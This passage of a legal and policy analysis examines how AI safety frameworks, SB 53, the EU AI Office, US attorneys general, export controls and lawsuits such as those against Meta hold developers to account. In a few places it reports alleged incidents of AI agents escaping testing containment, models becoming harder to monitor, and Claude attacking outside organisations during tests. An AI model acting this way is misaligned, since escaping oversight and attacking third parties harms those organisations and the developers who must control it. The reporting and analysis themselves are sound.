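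The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the 12 would score 54% overall, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a good deal without inventing anything new.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what the company will do to reduce a risk | 21% | 54% |
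| Identification: how it looks for risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and how it measures this | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. This matters for social harm because a company that looks only for risks already on its list will learn little about a new form of dependence.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure it. Their plans for preventing loss of control were also weak, and often described research the company hoped to do rather than safeguards it would apply. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

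Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice, so these scores do not measure how safe the companies are. They acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. The criteria build on a proposal led by one of the study's authors, and other experts might have weighted them differently. Companies in a young industry may have good reasons not to promise precise safeguards for models that do not exist yet.

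Vague language is a more serious problem for enforcement. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". A company that promises only to consider pausing can keep its promise by discussing a pause and then continuing development. Under SB 53, it therefore faces less legal risk than a company that promises to pause when a model crosses a defined threshold. This gives the more specific company's lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer wording next time.

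Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to constrain them. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing did much of the safety certification work on behalf of the regulator meant to oversee it. SB 53 gives the state a role in enforcement, but companies still largely write and carry out the policies themselves. Barkett and colleagues also argue that an organisation can complete every safety process correctly and still drift towards disaster, because each release without an accident makes the next one seem safer. Proving that a developer followed its framework would not show that the framework was adequate.

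### Anthropic's weaker commitment to pause

Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, withdrew one of the industry's best-known promises in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised more disclosure, including regular risk reports and outside review of some of them.

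Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it already had competitors when it made the original promise. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to withdraw it. Anthropic's decision also depends on its position in the race. Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk relative to competitors, since each can justify its conduct by pointing to the others.

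SB 53 did not prevent the change because Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the statute, and treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises outside the document that the state enforces. Even if the pause had been in the statutory framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification is still of some use to outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, which made it hard to tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat.

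### When a safety claim counts as deception

Consumer protection law can penalise a company for misleading people, though it does not usually require the company to promise anything about safety. It is more useful than SB 53 for social harm because it can apply to a claim about teenagers or mental health as easily as to one about weapons. Kumayama and colleagues note that California's False Advertising Law may also apply to the frameworks developers publish under SB 53. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place.

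On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

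If the state proves this, a policy that OpenAI was free to abandon will have legal consequences. The company did not have to promise constant oversight, but once it told the public it had it, the statement had to be true. An internal policy can then be evidence of what the company knew it should be doing.

Other states had raised the same discrepancy in August. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

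The number of incidents is also in dispute. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27. Publishing only some incidents is not necessarily deceptive, but it would be if OpenAI had led readers to think that the list was complete or that such events were rarer than they were.

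OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab had identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company takes the problem seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The lawsuit might seem unfair if competitors have the same problem, but any false statement by OpenAI would still be false.

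The complaint leads with two legal grounds, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. SB 53 is not one of them, although the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and so can be used to pursue breaches of other statutes. The older laws have practical advantages. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, and SB 53's enforcement section provides for money penalties but does not mention court orders. The nuisance claim also concerns whether OpenAI interfered with rights that the public shares, so it does not depend on OpenAI having made any promise about safety.

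Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, more directly concerns social harm. The suit has ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes two of the statements at issue: OpenAI called safety "core to our mission" on its website and told parents in LinkedIn advertisements that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections".

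A court could well treat these statements differently. US law generally tolerates *puffery*, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A claim that safety is core to a company's mission is hard to disprove. The claim that protections are "always-on" is more specific, because an investigator can check whether they were ever off. OpenAI might answer that a protection can be on and still fail in a particular conversation, so much would depend on what parents reasonably understood the advertisement to mean.

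*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a suit by investors against General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise. Cruise's executives had said its cars were "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". The court held that investors could not sue over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. They could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines Level 4 and the court could compare the claim with that definition.

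The same case shows how a report to a regulator can expose a misleading public statement. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to tell federal and state authorities what had actually happened. The court compared the two accounts and found that the difference was enough for the investors to allege that the public account was false and that Cruise knew it. In March 2025 the court allowed key parts of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

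Pao and colleagues expect the new AI laws to allow many more such comparisons. A developer might call its incident reporting "robust" at an investor conference when the framework it filed describes something much narrower. Such differences will matter more as developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic has filed a registration statement with the US securities regulator, and investors who later lose money could compare what it told them with what it told the state of California.

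Pao and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, recommend plain, non-technical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a statutory or industry definition. They also suggest checking for words like "all" and "fully", and documenting the factual basis for each claim. Documenting the basis would make public statements more accurate, but the advice on language may make them less informative. SB 53 also gives the people who write frameworks an incentive to be less informative.

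Warning the public about AI's dangers can also expose developers to lawsuits. Four days before California sued OpenAI, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the companies to halt further development. California accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public too much. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups instead rely heavily on the companies' own warnings of catastrophe, arguing that the companies are right about the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

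### Promises made to governments

A company can also make a binding promise in an agreement with an official who can object to its plans. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure, which the attorneys general overseeing its charitable assets could oppose. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the office secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized". According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, the agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

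A requirement to have a committee is much easier to enforce than one to prioritise safety, since the state can ask for the committee's records. But officials need leverage to negotiate such requirements. Bonta had it because OpenAI needed clearance for its restructuring. A developer that has always been an ordinary company may never need such clearance.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, has much less legal force. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments, and Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* calls it a self-regulatory framework.

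Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports the first firm dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards, unless the White House finishes early.

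A company does not break the law just by missing a deadline. The administration could criticise it publicly, and so might competitors that had paid for audits. But the company could face a deception case if it falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor. If that claim concerned how it manages catastrophic risk, the claim could also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

California law could give the Accord some further force. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards" and industry best practices into their frameworks. If the January standards qualify, developers will have to explain their approach to them. Any developer that promises in its framework to meet the standards will have to keep that promise until it amends it. Developers could instead write that they will take the standards into account as appropriate.

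## What can regulators do once they know of a risk?

A regulator may learn of a danger from an incident report, a published study or a newspaper, but it needs legal power to make a developer act. The EU has created such powers specifically for general-purpose AI models. US authorities rely mostly on consumer protection laws that predate chatbots, and in June 2026 the White House used export controls.

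### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office usually starts with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as the Office's preferred first tool. Officials ask a developer how it assesses and reduces risks, and clarify what the law requires. The developer cannot be fined for a vague answer at this stage.

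If dialogue is not enough, the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission formally request the documents that the AI Act requires developers to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. An internal study could reach a regulator this way. In the invented example of the chatbot that deepens dependence in one user in 200, the Office could request all the developer's research on emotional dependence, and the developer would have to hand over the study. But the request must specify what information the Commission wants and why, so someone at the Office must first think to ask for that research.

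Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can also evaluate the model itself, either because the information it has received is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Such access would be very useful for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but less useful for studying dependence, which takes weeks to develop. To study dependence, the Office would need the developer's data on users or a trial of its own.

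Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined.

The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but this provision does not mention Article 55, which sets out the duties on systemic risk. To request mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission must first have carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", whereas a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, these conditions would let the Commission recall a model without evaluating it, even though it would need an evaluation to request a smaller fix. However, measures are expected to be proportionate under EU law, so a recall without an evaluation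 would be hard to defend.

A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these commitments binding before closing the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. Commitments may be the most practical way to address a harm like dependence. The developer in the invented example could offer to turn off the chatbot's memory by default and to repeat its study a year later. If the Commission made these commitments binding, the developer would have a legal duty concerning dependence, even though no legislature had written one.

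Fines support all of these powers. Under ai-act-law.eu's text of *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to carry out a requested measure, denies access to a model, refuses to supply information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. Christoph gives a lower maximum for failing to cooperate, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of these breaches. A developer that hid an embarrassing study after the Commission had formally asked for it could therefore risk as large a fine as one that ignored the harm, even if its model later turned out to be safe. Article 91 also makes the developer responsible for what its lawyers supply.

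The Office cannot yet use all of these powers against older models. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Those models include GPT-4o, released in 2024, which some of OpenAI's early testers seemed attached to.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

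In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked leading developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Answers about monitoring could include evidence of social harm, but Virkkunen did not mention dependence or self-harm. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and a fine becomes possible only if the developer fails to answer that too.

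By September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to specific incidents.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to the Euronews report cited by Constantin. This step from informal cooperation to a formal demand is how the law is meant to work.

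According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions are much more useful than a bare incident report because they cover a pattern and the developer's response.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, it had not announced any model evaluation, corrective measure or fine under these powers.

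Four months is short for an EU investigation. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. Christoph argues that early proceedings can still change behaviour, because other platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using it. But if a case against an AI developer takes two years, the developer may have replaced the model several times before the Commission decides whether the original was safe.

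It also isn't clear that the Office's strongest powers suit the cases it has, since withdrawing an unreleased model from sale would achieve nothing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation", built around putting things on the market, and says there is no consensus on how the powers apply to a model still in testing.

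Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raises the further difficulty that a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify what precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem. Such a precaution would be a better remedy than a recall when a model escapes during testing, because it applies to how the developer tests. According to Stanciuc, the Commission may treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption.

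### How large are the penalties?

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year. For simplicity, treat a euro and a dollar as equal.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What it could mean for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation; $600 million would take 600 |
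| SB 1119, from July 2027 | $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation | $600 million if it affected 40,000 children |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | $600 million would take 240,000 violations |

The maximum EU fine equals about 11 days of this developer's turnover, while SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of it. If skipping a promised safety test let the developer release a model a week early, the extra revenue could easily exceed $1 million. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether a missing safeguard is one violation or a new one each day.

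The fixed amounts matter more for smaller companies. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the EU's €15 million maximum applies instead, which is 15% of turnover. The two EU limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. SB 53's duties for large developers begin at roughly that size, and SB 53's $1 million maximum is only 0.2% of such a company's turnover.

Because SB 1119 sets penalties per child, California could in theory impose a larger penalty for a chatbot that encourages children to depend on it than for breaking a promise about catastrophic risk. A popular chatbot could easily reach 40,000 children, though prosecutors would have to prove that the violation was intentional and that it affected each of them. For a negligent violation, the maximum is $5,000 per child, or $200 million for 40,000 children.

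All of these are maximums, and authorities rarely impose them. A fine also does not repair the harm, and it may do less to prevent further harm than an order to change the product. The EU can both fine a developer and require changes. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act allows regulators to halt a model's release or require substantive safeguards.

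### What US authorities have done with general powers

State attorneys general have been the most active American enforcers. They can investigate, demand documents and sue under consumer protection laws that cover almost any business, so they can act on a new harm without waiting for a legislature if the harm fits an existing legal category.

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. If a company refuses to comply with such a letter, the Attorney General has to sue and persuade a judge to order it to stop. xAI had already begun to restrict Grok's image editing under pressure from several governments, so it is hard to say how much the letter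 added.

Bonta could act this quickly partly because people were posting the images on a public social network. Nobody needed xAI's internal research to show that the harm was real. A user's dependence grows in private conversations, so an attorney general would have much more trouble noticing it, let alone proving it.

Investigators can uncover what a developer has not published, such as the additional losses of control that California says OpenAI acknowledged to them. A state that knows what to ask for can therefore learn far more than it would from an incident report under SB 53. But California's and Florida's suits against OpenAI may take years to reach a final judgment.

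The Federal Trade Commission has similar general powers nationwide. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It can also order companies to produce information, as it did in 2025 when it asked seven companies about companion chatbots. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can obtain an order telling the company what to do and seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

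These orders can be strict. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid used AI rather than developing it, but the case shows that regulators can stop a harmful use of AI under general consumer law, without an AI-specific statute.

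The FTC's willingness to act, and to keep its orders in force, depends on who runs it. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and obtained an order banning the company from selling a service for generating reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The product and the evidence had not changed.

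### The June 2026 export controls

The most forceful American intervention concerned two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The White House made it under a law meant for controlling exports. Anthropic had at first given Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software. On June 9, 2026, it released Fable, a version for the general public with safeguards against use for hacking.

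Later that month, the White House placed strict export controls on both models. Reuters' *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* explains that officials worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, had warned them of this. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and exposed no new capabilities. Export controls restrict supply to foreigners, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspended access altogether. The interruption was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public.

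In this case, a government acted on information about a model's risks more quickly and with greater effect than in any other discussed here. The action also had obvious drawbacks. Reuters notes that even close allies such as the United Kingdom could lose access to American models at short notice, which gives them a reason to build their own or to use Chinese models that nobody can switch off.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected to how the decision was made. In the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they call this use of export controls "arbitrary" and "unexplained", and warn that it will make companies delay new models. The European Commission must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline even to request a document, whereas the White House cut off two models without making clear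 to developers what would lead it to do so again.

The episode could also make developers less willing to disclose risks, though Anthropic's later behaviour suggests that this effect was not overwhelming. Anthropic had publicly warned how dangerous Mythos was, and Reuters suggests that Amodei may have invited tighter control of chatbots in general by doing so. A competitor could respond by describing its next model more modestly. However, Chilson and Thierer predict slower releases rather than less disclosure, and Anthropic might not have avoided the controls by keeping quiet, because the warning about Fable came from Amazon. Later that summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests, although one company's behaviour isn't much evidence about an industry.

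### Which harms can each authority reach?

The export controls worked because hacking is a matter of national security, so they would not help with a chatbot that makes people lonely.

The AI Office can in principle address the widest range of harms, because systemic risk can include damage to public health. But it deals with large-scale risks and cannot compensate an injured user. The Act also does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk, as Just Security points out, so the Office would have to decide how much dependence is too much. It has given little public sign that it wants to start with dependence. In November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its future work, according to Uuk.

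California's Attorney General can already take action against false claims about safety and, from July 2027, against many harms to children. It is harder to take action when an adult becomes dependent on a chatbot. If the developer had not misled anyone, the Attorney General would probably have to argue that releasing the chatbot was an unfair business practice.

The FTC could try the same argument, but under federal law a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer's own study showing that one user in 200 became more dependent would be excellent evidence of how common the injury was. But the FTC's policy since 1980 has been that emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough, so its lawyers would need to connect the dependence to a more concrete harm, such as damage to health or money spent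 on a subscription that a user felt unable to cancel.

None of these authorities could stop an employer from lawfully replacing its workers with AI.

### Do they have enough staff?

The AI Office is short of people. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most capable models as small, and says even fewer outside experts are able to evaluate those models. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

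A shortage of experts slows a regulator down and may also force it to accept much of what developers send it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check them. The power to fine companies for misleading answers is of little use if nobody at the Office can tell which answers are misleading.

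The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. To assess social harm, it would also need psychiatrists, epidemiologists and people who can run long trials, because a computer security expert is not necessarily better than other officials at judging whether a chatbot is making people ill. State attorneys general have much the same problem, and they also have many other industries to police.

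The Office's workload is also growing. Amendments to the AI Act under negotiation when Christoph wrote in May would have made the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. That would include ChatGPT, so officials would have to understand how hundreds of millions of people use it as well as what its underlying model can do.

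## How is a company's own research used against it in court?

A lawsuit can uncover research that a developer may never have to report to a government, such as a study of emotional dependence. The most complete examples so far concern Meta's social media apps. Two juries found against Meta in March 2026 after seeing its internal documents, and lawyers are now making similar arguments against AI developers.

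### From complaint to evidence

A suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person or government suing) says what happened and which laws the defendant broke. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss it. At this stage the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The plaintiff doesn't need the company's files yet, but needs enough facts from elsewhere, such as chat transcripts or the company's own publications, to make the claim plausible.

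If the claim survives, the case moves on to discovery, where the plaintiff's lawyers can request company records and usually question employees under oath. *The Role Of Operational Data In Tech Platform Liability Suits* (Hinton, Javed and Sappenfield, 2026) lists internal research, moderation records and safety metrics among the material plaintiffs now seek from technology companies. Courts are wary of second-hand statements, but they generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. A jury may therefore see a memo that a researcher wrote for a product team.

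A company can withhold confidential legal advice, but it cannot protect a business document just by involving a lawyer. When four states took Meta to trial in August 2026, the judge ruled that Meta had improperly blacked out business advice from its lawyers, as MLex (2026) reported.

How much a study helps depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | What an internal study can add |
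|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Proof that the company knew of the danger or could have foreseen it |
| Failure to warn | The company did not warn users of a danger it knew or should have known about | The date on which it learned of the danger |
| Design defect | A feature made the product unreasonably dangerous, often when a safer design was practical | A comparison with a less harmful version |
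| Deception | The company misled the public | A contrast between its findings and its public statements |

The hypothetical study of chatbot dependence would be useful for all four. It would be especially useful for a design claim because the older version of the chatbot, which lacked the memory and the warm manner, is an existing example of a safer design.

A company cannot fully protect itself from liability by avoiding research on harm. In the Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube, the court told jurors that they could hold a company liable if it "knew or should have known" of the danger, according to MLex. But it is much easier to prove what a company knew than what it should have known, which may still discourage some companies from doing the research.

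Research can also help the defence. A company that found a risk, changed the product and measured an improvement has good evidence that it took reasonable care. Amy Mushahwar, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026), advises companies with a safety programme to keep metrics, because a written policy does not prove that the engineering works.

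### Section 230 and claims about design

For many years, lawsuits against social media companies rarely reached discovery, the stage when plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal documents. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability for content that other people post. If a stranger's post encourages a teenager to self-harm, the teenager's family generally cannot sue the platform for publishing it. Companies raise Section 230 at the start of a case, and a judge who accepts the argument can dismiss the case before discovery begins.

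Plaintiffs have responded by suing over design. *Infinite scroll*, for example, keeps adding posts to the bottom of a page so that the user never reaches the end. Meta built that feature, even if others wrote the posts. Courts in New Mexico and Los Angeles let claims about design or consumer protection proceed. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* concludes that this allowed the plaintiffs to reach discovery, and that they won their cases through what they obtained there.

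The line between design and content is blurry. An endless feed of recipes would probably do little harm to most teenagers, so the harm depends partly on the feed's content. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the defendants objected many times during the five-week Los Angeles trial that questions were straying into content. An appeals court could decide that the trial judge drew the line in the wrong place.

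Section 230 should be less of an obstacle in suits against AI developers because, as Harrison Dupré (2026) points out in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, a chatbot's reply comes from the developer's own system. Stanford Law School adds that a system card could undermine a claim of neutrality, since a company that describes in detail how it shapes its model's answers will struggle to claim that it only carries other people's words.

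### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 under a 1970 consumer protection law, arguing that it had misled the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for children. Jurors watched a recorded interview under oath with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The interview covered what Meta knew from internal research about young users' negative experiences and how it had responded (Lee, 2026). Jurors also saw evidence that Meta had disregarded employees' warnings.

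On March 24, 2026, the jury found that Meta had violated the law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. The total was large mainly because there were so many violations.

In August, a judge then ruled on a separate claim, without the jury, that the design of Meta's apps had created a public nuisance by contributing to depression, self-harm and other problems among young people. Most of the payment he ordered, $420 million, is for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He also ordered Meta to change its apps in the state. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that the changes include a cap on how long people under 17 can use the platforms and limits on how chatbots interact with children. This case about social media has therefore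 produced a binding rule on chatbots, though it applies only to Meta in New Mexico.

The two payments total $942 million, which is just under six days of profit for Meta at its 2025 rate of about $60 billion a year. The changes to the apps may matter more to the company than the money. Meta said that it had been transparent about how hard it is to remove harmful content, that the claims misrepresented the facts, and that it would appeal.

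Internal research was only part of the state's case. Investigators also went undercover to show how predators could use the platforms to find children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). The jury might have found against Meta on that evidence alone.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The Los Angeles case concerned one person, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M. She said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that the addiction worsened her depression. Her lawyers had to prove that the companies were negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her.

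Zuckerberg testified for nearly six hours. In *Zuckerberg's Day in Court*, Weinberg describes how Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the courtroom dozens of internal emails and chats. IBTimes UK's *Meta Trial* reports on a 2018 memo that urged the company to "bring them in as tweens" and a 2020 review of how likely 11-year-olds were to keep returning to Facebook, which has a minimum age of 13.

Both documents concern growth and are not studies of harm. They helped Kaley's side by suggesting a motive and showing that Meta knew children were on its platforms. Companies produce such material in the normal course of business, so a company that stopped studying harm would still have plenty of embarrassing files.

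Lanier also asked about beauty filters, which change how a user's face looks in photographs. Kaley had often used them, and her suit says they contributed to a distorted view of her body. In WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’*, Zuckerberg explains that Meta let people use the filters but decided not to recommend them, to balance safety and self-expression. This might be a reasonable compromise, but in describing it he also concedes that Meta had considered the filters' safety and knew there was a concern.

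On March 25 the jury found both companies negligent by a vote of 10 to 2, concluding that they knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. It awarded Kaley $3 million for her injuries and another $3 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the companies. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so evidence of what a company knew can affect the size of an award as well as who wins.

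Kaley's lawyers said evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube said the case was based on a misunderstanding of its service, which it considers a streaming platform, not a social media site.

### What happened after the verdicts

The trial judge in Los Angeles refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed its notice of appeal in July. YouTube also said it would appeal. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the companies had some strong grounds for appeal and that the verdicts "might be reduced or wiped away entirely".

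Most of the later cases ended before anyone could reach a verdict:

| Case | Internal evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, state court, summer 2026 | Meta's research on teenagers | Settled in August |
| Four states, federal court in Oakland, August 2026 | Emails and chats, some of them new to the public | Settled within ten days of the trial's start |
| Second Los Angeles test case, October 2026 | None presented to a jury | Meta and Snap settled during jury selection |

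Tennessee's Attorney General told jurors that Meta's employees had seen harm to teenagers in the company's own research, but that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. A Meta safety executive later testified that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram, though she believed there was evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). Researchers can rarely rule anything out completely, but jurors may hear this ordinary scientific caution as an admission.

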